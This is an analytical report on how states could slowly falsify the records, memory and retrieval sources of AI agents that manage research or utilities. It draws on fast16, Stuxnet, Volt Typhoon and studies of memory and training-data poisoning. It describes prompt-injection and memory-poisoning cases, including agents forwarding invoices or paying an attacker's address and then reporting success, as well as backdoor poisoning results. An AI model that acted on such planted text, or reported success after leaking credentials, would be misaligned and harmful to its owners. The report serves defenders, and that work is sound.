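# Slow, covert data manipulation by states against AI agents that manage intellectual property or infrastructure

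## What slow data manipulation is and which agents it threatens

Data manipulation is the deliberate changing, adding or withholding of data so that whoever relies on it makes wrong decisions. The practice is older than AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Manipulation* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers intruders who insert, delete or alter data to affect a business process, an organisation's understanding of its own situation, or a decision. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1565.001 Stored Data Manipulation* lists ordinary material, including office files, databases and stored emails. Manipulation is slow when the attacker spreads it over months or years, in changes too small for anyone to notice.

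An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task over many steps by reading data and using software tools. An agent that plans maintenance or sorts research results works only from records, without directly observing the equipment or laboratory. A government that wants a rival's secrets, or leverage over its infrastructure, can therefore supply slightly false records and let the agent work as usual, instead of breaking the agent.

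### How an agent works

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (often by running a function that the model has chosen) and puts the result into the next prompt. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agents with memory, add what happens between one task and the next. Each task is a session, and in their set-up a session runs as follows:

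1. The software searches the agent's stored notes for entries that seem to bear on the request, and places them before the model together with the request.
2. The model decides on a step and calls a tool, such as a database query, a web search or a file edit.
3. The tool returns a result. The model reads it and either takes another step or gives its answer.
4. When the session ends, the software turns the record of it, including the tool results, into new or revised notes.

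Let Mₜ be the memory after session t, xₜ the user's request and τₜ the full record of the session. The search ρ produces the context cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), and the update U produces the new memory Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ). Text that a tool returned in session t is part of τₜ, so it can pass into Mₜ and from there into every later session. Neither formula has a term for whether the text was true. In practice, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, once the model decides to store an entry, typically nothing checks it before it is saved, and the agent later treats it as trusted knowledge.

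Agent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Dash and colleagues divide it into facts about the user or the surroundings, records of what the agent tried and how it turned out, and procedures that the agent can load and follow again. In retrieval, software selects stored text and gives it to the model when a task seems to need it. The text can come from an organisation's own documents as well as the agent's notes. In what NIST calls retrieval-augmented generation, a separate search system picks passages from a knowledge base and adds them to the prompt. Operators, and anyone else who can edit the knowledge base, can therefore change what the agent works from without retraining the model.

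### Two example agents

Two invented agents serve as examples from here on. The research agent manages a manufacturer's research files, patent searches and code. The utility agent advises a water and power company on maintenance and operating settings.

| | Research agent | Utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Test results, design documents, patent databases, scientific papers, suppliers' data sheets, code repositories, emails from patent lawyers | Sensor histories, maintenance records, water analyses, weather and demand forecasts, equipment makers' bulletins |
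| Remembers | Which materials and designs failed, which patents stand in the way, how test rigs behave, which code libraries the engineers prefer | Each machine's normal range, past faults and their remedies, operators' preferences, makers' advice on service intervals |
| May change without approval | Summaries and tags on files, the order of the test queue, confidentiality labels on new documents | Work orders and the maintenance calendar, within the budget |
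| May only propose | Patent claims, changes to product code | Pressures, chemical doses, load limits and other settings, which an operator enters |

Both agents have limited authority. The research agent cannot send files outside the company, and the utility agent cannot control the operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run pumps, turbines and switches. Still, they influence which experiment comes next and which transformer waits another year. People approve the weightier decisions, but they usually rely on a summary that the agent wrote.

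### Theft, destruction, hijacking and false facts

People often confuse four attacks on an agent's data: theft, destruction, hijacking and falsification. Theft copies the data without changing it, so a manufacturer whose research files are stolen loses its secret, but its agent's conclusions remain sound. Destruction removes the data or makes it unusable, and someone soon notices because work stops. NIST classes theft as a privacy compromise and destruction as an availability breakdown. It classes both hijacking an agent and falsifying its facts as integrity violations, in which an attacker makes a system work against its intended objectives, but the difference between the two matters a good deal to a defender.

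An attacker hijacks an agent by giving it new instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. NIST notes that this works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates a user's preference, so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an address the attacker chooses. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice. In both cases the agent does something its owner would have forbidden, and a person who reads the log has a fair chance of recognising it.

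An attacker can mislead an agent by altering its data, without making it exceed its permissions. Suppose a utility's agent schedules a service when a pump's vibration passes 7 millimetres per second. The pump vibrates at 7.4, but an attacker has lowered the stored reading to 6.7, so the agent postpones the service. The agent has correctly applied a sound rule to a false reading. It is allowed to postpone services, and an auditor who reran the decision on the same records would reach the same answer. A research agent can go wrong in the same way. If an altered test file shows a promising alloy cracking early, the agent will rank the alloy low and give an explanation that matches the file.

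The same pattern appears among trading agents. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports on a paper that classifies attacks by the part of the agent they target, including perception, reasoning, memory and action. In one of the paper's scenarios, a forged financial report causes many trading agents to sell at once. None of them has to disobey its owner, because each reacts to the bad news as its owner would want.

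Dash and colleagues tested a form of this attack on memory, which they call "policy conformant fact injection". The attacker presents an invented fact as ordinary knowledge of the field, with no command attached. The agent stores the fact because it looks relevant, and a filter that searches for hostile instructions won't detect it.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little such an entry needs to stand out. An airline-booking agent retrieves five stored memories before it searches for a flight and pays. One harmless memory looks suspicious on the usual statistical measures, while another that looks routine supplies a payment address controlled by an attacker. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. This case falls between hijacking and false facts, because the agent was carrying out the purchase the user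 wanted, but with one wrong detail. So does the false invoice preference, which is a claim about the user that works as an order. Defenders will meet many such mixed cases, and it is useful to ask of each whether the agent had to do anything its owner would not have allowed.

### Where the false fact sits

A false fact can reach a decision from the model itself, the agent's memory or the records the agent consults, and the remedy depends on the source.

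Training-data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. NIST uses the term "data poisoning" only for attacks at this stage. It classifies the poisoning of a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, even though a planted document may contain only a false statement and no instructions. Guidance on data poisoning may therefore be little help to a utility if an intruder has edited its sensor history.

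In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an agent to store false facts or hostile instructions that affect later sessions. Dash and colleagues stress that the attacker only has to succeed in writing to memory once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection must be in the model's context each time it is to work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attackers who use an agent's tools to feed it corrupted inputs, which it then saves as part of its regular operation. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) use the term "sleeper memory poisoning" for a fabricated memory that lies dormant and re-emerges in later conversations.

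For an agent that handles code, like the manufacturer's, an attack can start with a routine installation prompt. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by OWASP, a non-profit that lists software risks, describes a weakness that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a code repository, let the agent help and approved the installation of a dependency. The attacker's content then reached persistent memory and shaped the agent's behaviour across projects and after reboots. Anthropic closed that particular path after Cisco reported it. That case involved hostile instructions, but a false fact about a supplier or a test rig could persist in memory in much the same way. The OWASP piece concludes that memory is part of a system's security-relevant state and deserves the scrutiny that organisations already give to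 credentials.

An attacker can also alter the records an agent reads, such as sensor histories, test files or patent databases, without touching its model or memory. Wiping the agent's memory then has no lasting effect, because the agent reads the false records again in its next session. If the owner corrects the records but not the memory, the notes the agent took from the false version continue to affect its decisions.

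### What a patient state adds

Slow drift is manipulation by many small changes, each within normal variation. Suppose an attacker lowers the pump's stored vibration reading by a further 0.2 per cent each week. If honest readings vary by 2 per cent from week to week, no single week stands out. After 52 weeks the stored reading is 0.998⁵², or about 90 per cent, of the true value, so a true reading of 7.4 is stored as 6.7. After two years it is about 81 per cent. A check that compares each week with the week before will pass every reading. If the agent's own note of the pump's normal range draws on the same history, that range will move down as well.

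The literature does not use the word "drift" consistently. Pan and colleagues use "memory drift" for any misleading memory that diverts an agent, including one that an attacker planted in a single step. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary of an OWASP risk category, is closer to the sense used here. It lists repeated small corruptions that shift an agent's stored knowledge over time, but it offers no measurements.

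Drift on this scale requires an attacker who can wait. A state actor is a government service or a group that works for one. The closest standard term is *advanced persistent threat*, which NIST's glossary defines as an adversary with great expertise and resources. Such an adversary attacks by several means, including cyber, physical and deceptive ones. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to the defender's resistance, and may establish a position now to do damage later. The definition does not require the adversary to be a government, but few others can sustain this kind of effort for years.

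An intruder needs patience both before and after entering the first false value. MITRE ATT&CK notes that to get the desired effect on a complex system, an adversary would probably need special expertise, perhaps specialised software, and a long period of gathering information. The intruder must learn which readings the utility agent weighs and how much they vary. Intruders may therefore steal data to prepare for changing it, so a utility that finds evidence of copying should not assume that copying was the only aim.

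An attacker who uses several routes weakens the obvious defence of comparing one source with another. Someone who alters the manufacturer's test file can also publish a paper with matching results where the research agent will find it, so the two sources agree on the same false data.

A state can tolerate delays that would ruin most criminal schemes. It benefits if a rival's research programme spends two years on the wrong alloy, even if nobody can say when the benefit arrived. It also has a strong reason to stay hidden, because false data is useful only while the victim trusts it, and discovery would prompt the victim to check everything else. Unlike an extortionist, a manipulator never has to contact the victim. The idea is not new; the sabotage software fast16 quietly altered the results of engineering calculations.

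Slow manipulation does not prove that a state is responsible, because a criminal group, a competitor or a disgruntled employee could also work slowly. MITRE ATT&CK records that FIN13, a group it lists for financial theft, took money in small amounts by inserting fraudulent transactions that imitated legitimate behaviour into compromised networks.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that researchers account for most demonstrations. Rob O'Connor of Insight, a technology company, expects attackers to turn to gradual influence over an agent's understanding. The research may understate what a state could do, because Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who can neither read nor directly modify the agent's memory and does not know which model it runs on. An intelligence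 service with an intruder in the network or a recruit on the staff would not always face those limits.

### The defender's task

Defending either agent takes several steps, and their order matters because each one narrows the next. The defender first asks whether any state has a reason to mislead this manufacturer or this utility, and whether states have done comparable things before. The defender then lists the routes by which outside data reaches the agent and assesses which of that data the agent keeps in memory and acts on. This makes it possible to estimate the damage, which for the research agent means lost time, weak patents and exposed secrets, and for the utility agent means worn machines, unsafe water or a failed supply. The defender uses the estimate to decide which data to monitor and which protections are worth their cost. Investigation comes last, when a decision looks wrong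 and the defender must find out whether the agent erred, a sensor failed or an adversary interfered, but it needs some preparation years ahead. For example, a utility that kept no unaltered copy of its sensor history in the first year will struggle in the third to establish what the readings originally were.

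## Judging the threat from what states have done

A manufacturer or utility deciding how much to spend on protecting its AI agent needs to know whether any state would bother to mislead that agent. There is a precedent from long before AI agents existed. In the summer of 2005, someone built fast16, Windows malware that changed the results of engineering simulations while the simulation software appeared to run normally. It did not steal or erase data. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis, appeared in April. Symantec's *Fast16* followed in May and looked more closely at how the malware changed the results. Both companies sell security products, but they examined the same files and largely agree on how the malware works.

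### How fast16 falsified calculations

The malware worked in five steps:

1. A carrier program installed itself as a Windows service, with the other parts packed inside it.
2. It looked for other machines on the same network and copied itself to them through shared folders, relying on weak passwords or on the rights of the logged-on user.
3. It installed a driver, a low-level component that started with the computer and sat between the programs and the disk.
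4. When Windows read a program file, the driver checked whether Intel's compiler had produced it and compared its code with a table of 101 rules.
5. Where a rule matched, the driver changed the code in the computer's memory, so that the program ran with the attacker's instructions added. The stored program file kept its original content.

Each rule matches a short sequence of machine code that occurs in very few programs. SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, turned the rules into search signatures and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more signatures, and they were precision tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics. The closest matches were LS-DYNA (which simulates crashes and explosions), PKPM (which analyses building structures) and MOHID (which models water flows). Symantec later confirmed that LS-DYNA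 was a target and identified a second, AUTODYN.

Most of the rules only redirect the program. Symantec found three added routines that falsify the results by scaling down some of the values the program has calculated. One leaves certain passes through the calculation untouched and cuts the chosen outputs to a tenth in others. The other two reduce outputs gradually, so the gap between the true and reported values widens during the run and a graph of the results shows no sudden step.

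The routines act only when the user is running a full-scale simulation of a detonation with particular kinds of model and the simulated values have passed set thresholds. Symantec concludes that the attackers almost certainly wanted to sabotage research on nuclear weapons. A car maker using the same program for crash tests would have received correct results, and a suspicious engineer who tested the software on a small standard problem very likely would have too.

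An engineer who doubts a result can also repeat the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne points out that this check would have exposed the sabotage, but that the spreading component made the check less likely to succeed. A second machine on the same network could carry the same driver and return the same wrong answer. The check needs an independent reference, meaning a measurement, copy or calculation that the attacker cannot change along with the original. The manufacturer's research agent has the same problem if it compares results from two simulation servers that share a network and administrator passwords.

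The attackers also had to keep the malware up to date. Symantec sorted the rules into nine or ten groups, each made for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and infers that the attackers followed their targets' software updates for years. Unlike slow drift, which moves a stored value a little each week, fast16 applied a strong distortion to a few selected runs and kept doing so from one version to the next.

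Maintaining the attack took a lot of work, because a new build of the program could break it. Falsifying the records an AI agent reads would take less upkeep. A wrong figure in a table of test results stays wrong when the owner switches the agent to a newer model, although the new model may give the figure more or less weight.

### Who built fast16, and whether it worked

SentinelLABS found fast16's carrier program while looking for early malware that contained Lua, a small scripting language, not through a complaint from a victim. Someone had uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, nearly a decade earlier, and only one scanning engine classed it as malicious, with limited confidence.

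A file path inside the carrier led the team at SentinelLABS to the name "fast16", which also appears in a 2017 leak of US National Security Agency (NSA) tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The leak included a list of drivers that operators might find on a target's computer, indicating which ones belonged to friendly operations and when to withdraw. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The team also found version-control marks typical of old Unix systems, which suggested to them that the programmers came from a government or military engineering environment.

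This evidence makes a well-funded state programme likely. It also shows that whoever wrote the NSA's list knew of the driver and wanted operators to leave it alone, as one would expect if the tool belonged to the United States or an ally. It does not establish who wrote the code, and SentinelOne names no country.

The Chinese security firm Antiy does name a state, treating American responsibility for fast16 as a fact. Its *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* praises the technical work but argues that SentinelOne published at a time of high tension between the United States and Iran to intimidate Iran with a display of American skill. Antiy's evidence for this motive is the timing, the tone of SentinelOne's report and the company's ties to the US government. Antiy has its own interests here, because a SentinelOne researcher had publicly criticised its term for the most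 capable attackers, and it presents fast16 as proof that the term was right.

Antiy dates the two operations more convincingly than SentinelOne, which claims that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. SentinelOne's figure runs from the year fast16 was compiled to 2010, when a security firm discovered Stuxnet. Antiy puts Stuxnet's first attack in 2008, after an implant in 2007, and Symantec puts the gap at about two years. The correction means that the two operations may have belonged to the same period and that states were already trying more than one way of falsifying data.

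The effect of fast16 is harder to establish. Antiy described changes so small that they often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit and did harm only by accumulating. Its examples were bridges and dams that fail years after a faulty calculation. Symantec later measured a much larger change, a cut to a tenth of the true value. It has not confirmed that fast16 targeted the structural and water-modelling programs, though it allows that some rules may belong to other software. Antiy's examples are therefore possible effects of such a technique rather than documented effects of fast16.

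Symantec doubts that the users were always fooled. The malware changed single outputs without changing the values that depended on them, so an expert might have noticed that the numbers no longer agreed. Symantec also points to the order of the rule groups, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. The attackers added a group for an older version of the software after they had covered a newer one, perhaps because the users saw strange results and went back to the old version. Symantec considers false successes, false failures and plain anomalies all possible, and thinks that any of them would probably have delayed the work.

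An operation can succeed without making anyone believe a particular falsehood, because researchers lose months when they distrust their tools, repeat their runs and reinstall their software. The research agent could make this easier if it passed on only the final figures, because the engineers wouldn't see that related values no longer agreed. But if the company asks the agent to check those values on every run, it may do better than a tired specialist.

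### Stuxnet and Volt Typhoon

Stuxnet acted more directly on machines than fast16 did. It altered the commands that controllers sent to centrifuge motors, so the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while operators saw normal-looking readings. Antiy says Stuxnet destroyed equipment within a short time, so the victim could find out fairly quickly, while fast16 misled people into making bad decisions whose results might appear years later. By Antiy's own dates, however, Stuxnet was discovered about two years after its first attack. False readings can hide even physical damage for a long time, because engineers tend to look first for a faulty part or a careless operator.

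Stuxnet is the closer precedent for the utility agent. If an attacker falsifies readings before they are recorded, the agent receives data that agree with one another and with every copy the utility keeps. A fast16-style attack would instead corrupt the calculations made from the readings, for example in the program that calculates how much life a transformer has left.

Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state, is a precedent for long, covert operations against infrastructure. In February 2024 US agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included operators of energy, water, transport and communications systems, and the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. They reported that it had stolen credentials and kept its access hidden, but did not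 accuse it of falsifying records.

Such access also gives an intruder time to make the preparations that slow manipulation needs. Antiy cites American military doctrine, which holds that the access and knowledge gained by spying on a network can quickly support an attack on it.

Even so, Volt Typhoon's apparent aim is evidence against slow manipulation as much as for it. A group that is saving its access for a crisis has good reason to change nothing until then, because every false value gives the utility a chance to notice the intruder. A state would choose slow manipulation only if it valued two years of badly timed maintenance more than the ability to cut off the water on a chosen day. The manufacturer's case is different. If a state wants to hold back a rival's research, it benefits from the delay itself and has no reason to save its access for later.

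### States using AI to attack

The events of 2026 show how far states have turned their attention to AI. Much of the public evidence comes from reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, published in February, May, September and November. News reports often group very different activities together, but a defender should distinguish between attackers' use of AI as a tool, theft of AI research, and interference with a victim's own agent.

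Most of the state activity in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) involves using AI as a tool. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. APT27, linked to China, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a relay network for hiding the origin of attacks. A suspected Chinese group ran agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent used a memory system to track the targets' exposed points.

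The September report continued the pattern. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group, BASIN CASTLE, that used language models to research targets and solve problems during intrusions. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), another China-linked group tried to use Gemini to build an automated system for testing and entering networks. The group got no further than attempts, and Google disabled its accounts and other assets. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

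In November, Google announced that it had found an intrusion with no human involvement at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system compared software before and after security updates to infer the flaw each update had fixed, then wrote an attack and carried it out. Google did not name a group or state, and it described the hackers as Russian-speaking based on comments in their code.

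Little of this resembles slow manipulation. The automated tools in the November case work fast but leave many traces, and a slow manipulator needs to leave almost none. AI is more likely to help with the preparation. In May Google described attackers who asked models about the internal structure and business partners of large companies, and about the hardware and software that particular victims used. Such research used to take considerable manual work.

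### States stealing AI research

Theft from organisations that develop or use AI also increased in 2026. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese account of the September report, lists the stolen assets as companies' own models, research data, source code, prompts, and skill files containing agents' instructions for particular jobs. Many of the thieves wanted money. In one case, intruders took drug research and AI models from a medical organisation and demanded a ransom.

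At least one state-linked group seeks the kind of intellectual property these agents manage. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli report on Google's findings, describes UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group that steals intellectual property and AI research from academic, medical and defence institutions in North America. The group also installs open-source models in its victims' cloud accounts, which lets it use their computing power without paying.

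Another form of theft is to copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. ITmedia mentions one such attempt against Google, with more than 100 million prompts, but doesn't name a state behind it. In February Google had attributed the frequent attempts it detected to private companies and researchers, according to *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. Defenders should therefore not treat every attempt to copy a model as evidence of state interest.

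For the manufacturer, the theft of prompts and skill files deserves more attention than the loss of a model. These files show which sources the research agent consults, how it ranks them and what it passes to a human for approval. A thief who has them could test false data on a copy of the agent before trying it on the real one. None of the 2026 accounts describes a state doing this, but intruders now steal the material needed for such a test.

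### States interfering with a victim's agent

In February, Google had seen no state-type group directly attack a leading model or a generative AI product. In May, it judged that the models remained hard to compromise but that the software around them was weaker, including connectors to outside data and files that configure an agent's skills. Google sells such models and so has an interest in judging them secure, but the cases that followed support its conclusion.

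The closest case came to light in November. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that a suspected North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the attackers posed as recruiters, invited employees to a fake meeting page and persuaded them to run a supposed diagnostic script. Once inside, they changed the Claude Code settings in the victims' internal code repositories. When a developer opened one of these repositories with Claude Code, the altered settings downloaded a backdoor. The attackers named their access tokens after Microsoft Copilot to make them look like part of a normal AI tool.

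The operation used the agent to deliver ordinary malware. It did not give the agent false facts or try to change its conclusions, and a monitoring system could record the download. The criminal group TeamPCP has also hidden harmful settings for coding assistants in project folders, so the method is not unique to states.

The group's access matters more than its malware. To change the settings, the group needed write permission for an internal repository that the agent reads and the developers trust. If the manufacturer also keeps test results or design notes there, an intruder with that permission could alter them too, and a search for malicious code would not find the change.

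### Whether a confirmed case exists

Confirming a case would require evidence that someone changed the data, that the change was deliberate, that an AI agent relied on it, and that a state was responsible. None of the operations described here meets all four conditions. The table shows how much of a slow manipulation each one included.

| Part of the operation | Precedent | Directed at an AI agent? |
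|---|---|---|
| Keeping covert access for years | Volt Typhoon | No report of it |
| Falsifying results across successive software versions | fast16, probably by a state | No, at engineers using simulation software |
| Showing normal readings while equipment misbehaves | Stuxnet | No, at human operators |
| Changing files that an agent's software loads | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, suspected North Korean | Yes, to install a backdoor |
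| Feeding an agent false facts for months | None of these operations | Not shown |

How much comfort a defender can take from the empty last row depends on how likely such an operation would be to come to light. Let p be the probability, before looking at the public record, that some state has already manipulated an agent in this way. Let d be the probability that such an operation would have become public by now. If no report exists, the revised probability is

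p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose a defender starts with p = 20 per cent. If nine out of ten such operations became public (d = 0.9), silence would reduce the estimate to about 2 per cent. If only one in twenty did (d = 0.05), the estimate would fall only to about 19 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate how heavily the argument depends on d.

There are good reasons to think d is small. About 21 years passed between the building of fast16 and its public analysis, and for nearly ten of those years the carrier program was in a collection that security firms search every day. Researchers found fast16 only because they were interested in an old scripting language. Agents that keep memories and work on company records have been widely used for only a short time, so even an operation that began early would have been running for far less than 21 years.

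Google's sources also have gaps. According to Financial Express, the September report draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, on misuse of Gemini, and on activity in criminal forums and elsewhere. Companies usually call in investigators after they notice a break-in. A manufacturer that abandons an alloy because of false test results thinks the alloy is poor, so it has no reason to call them. The data on Gemini misuse would not include a state that changed the results by hand or with a model running on its own computers.

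One case cannot establish the value of d, however, because nobody can count the operations that are still hidden, and fast16 attracts attention partly because it stayed hidden for so long. The formula also never gives a result higher than p, so a defender who becomes more worried because nothing has come to light is making a mistake.

States may also have held back from falsifying data for practical reasons. The gain from falsifying a design is less certain than the gain from stealing it. The makers of fast16 knew the target's software in detail, yet they may still have produced results that looked odd to the people they meant to deceive. An agent adds uncertainty because it may ignore the false file, or a person may reject its proposal. Changing data also risks losing the access that a spy service uses for theft.

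The record supports treating slow manipulation of an agent as a realistic possibility for a small number of organisations, but it gives no basis for estimating how often such manipulation happens. fast16 had rules for a handful of programs and one type of calculation, which suggests that states reserve such effort for work of national importance. A manufacturer of kitchen equipment can reasonably give this threat low priority. But if it develops an alloy for submarines or reactors, a foreign government has a motive, and the theft of the manufacturer's files would be a reason to check the remaining copies for changes.

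The utility, by contrast, should plan for an intruder who can read its records and perhaps write to them, because states have already sought long-term access to companies like it. It is less certain that the intruder would use this access to mislead the agent, for the reasons that apply to Volt Typhoon. A smaller utility may still matter to a foreign state if it supplies a port, a military base or a large data centre.

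## Listing the routes by which outside data reaches an agent

An organisation that might interest a foreign state needs a list of every route by which outsiders can get data to its agent. It is better to build this list from the agent's logs than from system diagrams, which record only the connections the designers intended. The organisation can take a month of logs, note everything the agent read, and trace each item back to the people who could have changed it.

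Suppose the utility agent's notes give a pump's service interval as 18 months. The agent took the figure from the maintenance database, and a technician had entered it there from a bulletin on the pump maker's website. An attacker could change it in the notes, in the database or on the website, and the utility doesn't control the website. Tracing the figure also shows whether other records share its source. If the figure in the operators' handbook came from the same bulletin, its agreement with the database isn't independent evidence that 18 months is correct.

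Most items fall into six groups, listed here from most distant to closest. A package is ready-made software that developers download from a public registry. A connected tool is a program or data service that the agent calls while it works.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | Who else receives it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose published text a model developer collects | Until the owner changes models, unless later training weakens it | Every user of the model | Almost none in the model; web archives may hold the text |
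| Public web pages | Anyone | Until the page changes or the owner blocks the site | Everyone whose search finds the page | The page and its archived copies |
| Packages and their descriptions | Anyone, for a new package; its maintainers or a thief with their access, for an established one | Hours to months | Everyone who installs it | The registry's version history |
| Suppliers' documents and email | The supplier's staff and intruders; anyone can send an email | Until the next edition, sometimes years | The supplier's other customers, or nobody | Message headers and the supplier's own copy |
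| Connected tools | The tool's operator and whoever supplies its data | As long as the tool returns the false answer | Usually the tool's other users | Call logs, if the owner keeps full answers |
| Internal records | Staff, contractors, software with write permission, and anyone who steals an account | Until someone corrects the record | Nobody | An edit under a legitimate user's name |

A false value can outlast its route if the agent has stored it in memory.

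### Training data

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the best-known experiment on this route in October 2025. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of a model's training data or a fixed number of documents.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger phrase with random words. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

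A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a clear breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text, yet the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

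Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, whereas a slow manipulator wants a plausible answer that is slightly wrong, without having to get a trigger phrase into the request. Souly and colleagues did not test complex behaviour, or whether the effect survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic describes the tested effects as "low-stakes behaviors" and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed, so defenders should not treat 250 poisoned documents as a universal threshold.

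Anthropic also argues that attackers have more trouble getting chosen text into a training set than producing enough of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who posts comments on other people's web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many model developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then simulated planted comments, without touching live sites, and passed the pages through standard extraction and filtering. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries a planted comment into the training data is therefore

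0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues allow for lower survival and give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. A state could manage that with automated posting, but it could not choose which developers collected the text.

The same team tested a subtler effect, a preference for one of two rival companies, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The preference was clear in the raw models, but training them as assistants removed much of it. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift in preference, and one with 709 million kept under 15 per cent. By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful action tied to a trigger survived when the model was later trained on clean data to become an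 agent, and that the agent behaved normally on ordinary tests. They also found that larger models were more susceptible.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different kinds and amounts of poisoned data. Neither produced a model that misstates the properties of one manufacturer's alloy. A state with that aim would have little reason to start by poisoning training data, which is fortunate because an agent's owner can rarely inspect that data.

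### Public web pages

Agents that search the web can encounter false text that was not in their training data. The largest known effort to spread such text is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unconnected to the newspaper *Pravda*. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual language model, puts the network at more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites write little themselves. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they repeat material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

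Researchers disagree about how certain it is that the network targets chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called the tactic "LLM grooming", but its team wrote only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research unit of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape some models' answers. The case for intent is reasonable but circumstantial. The main evidence is that the network publishes an enormous amount for very few readers. The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The network also gives web crawlers full directories of its pages, but any site that wants to rank well in search engines does the same.

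The network's success is harder to judge. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. But few reliable outlets had covered these stories or had reason to, so a chatbot searching for them would find mostly pages that spread them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda.

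DFRLab has since measured how much of the network's material reaches Common Crawl. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had appeared in one monthly release of about two billion items, they would have made up one item in 50,000. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from them, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of the articles.

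Its tests on older material gave mixed results:

- The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times.
- It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
- Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, reached the archive empty, because their text loads through scripts that the crawler does not run.

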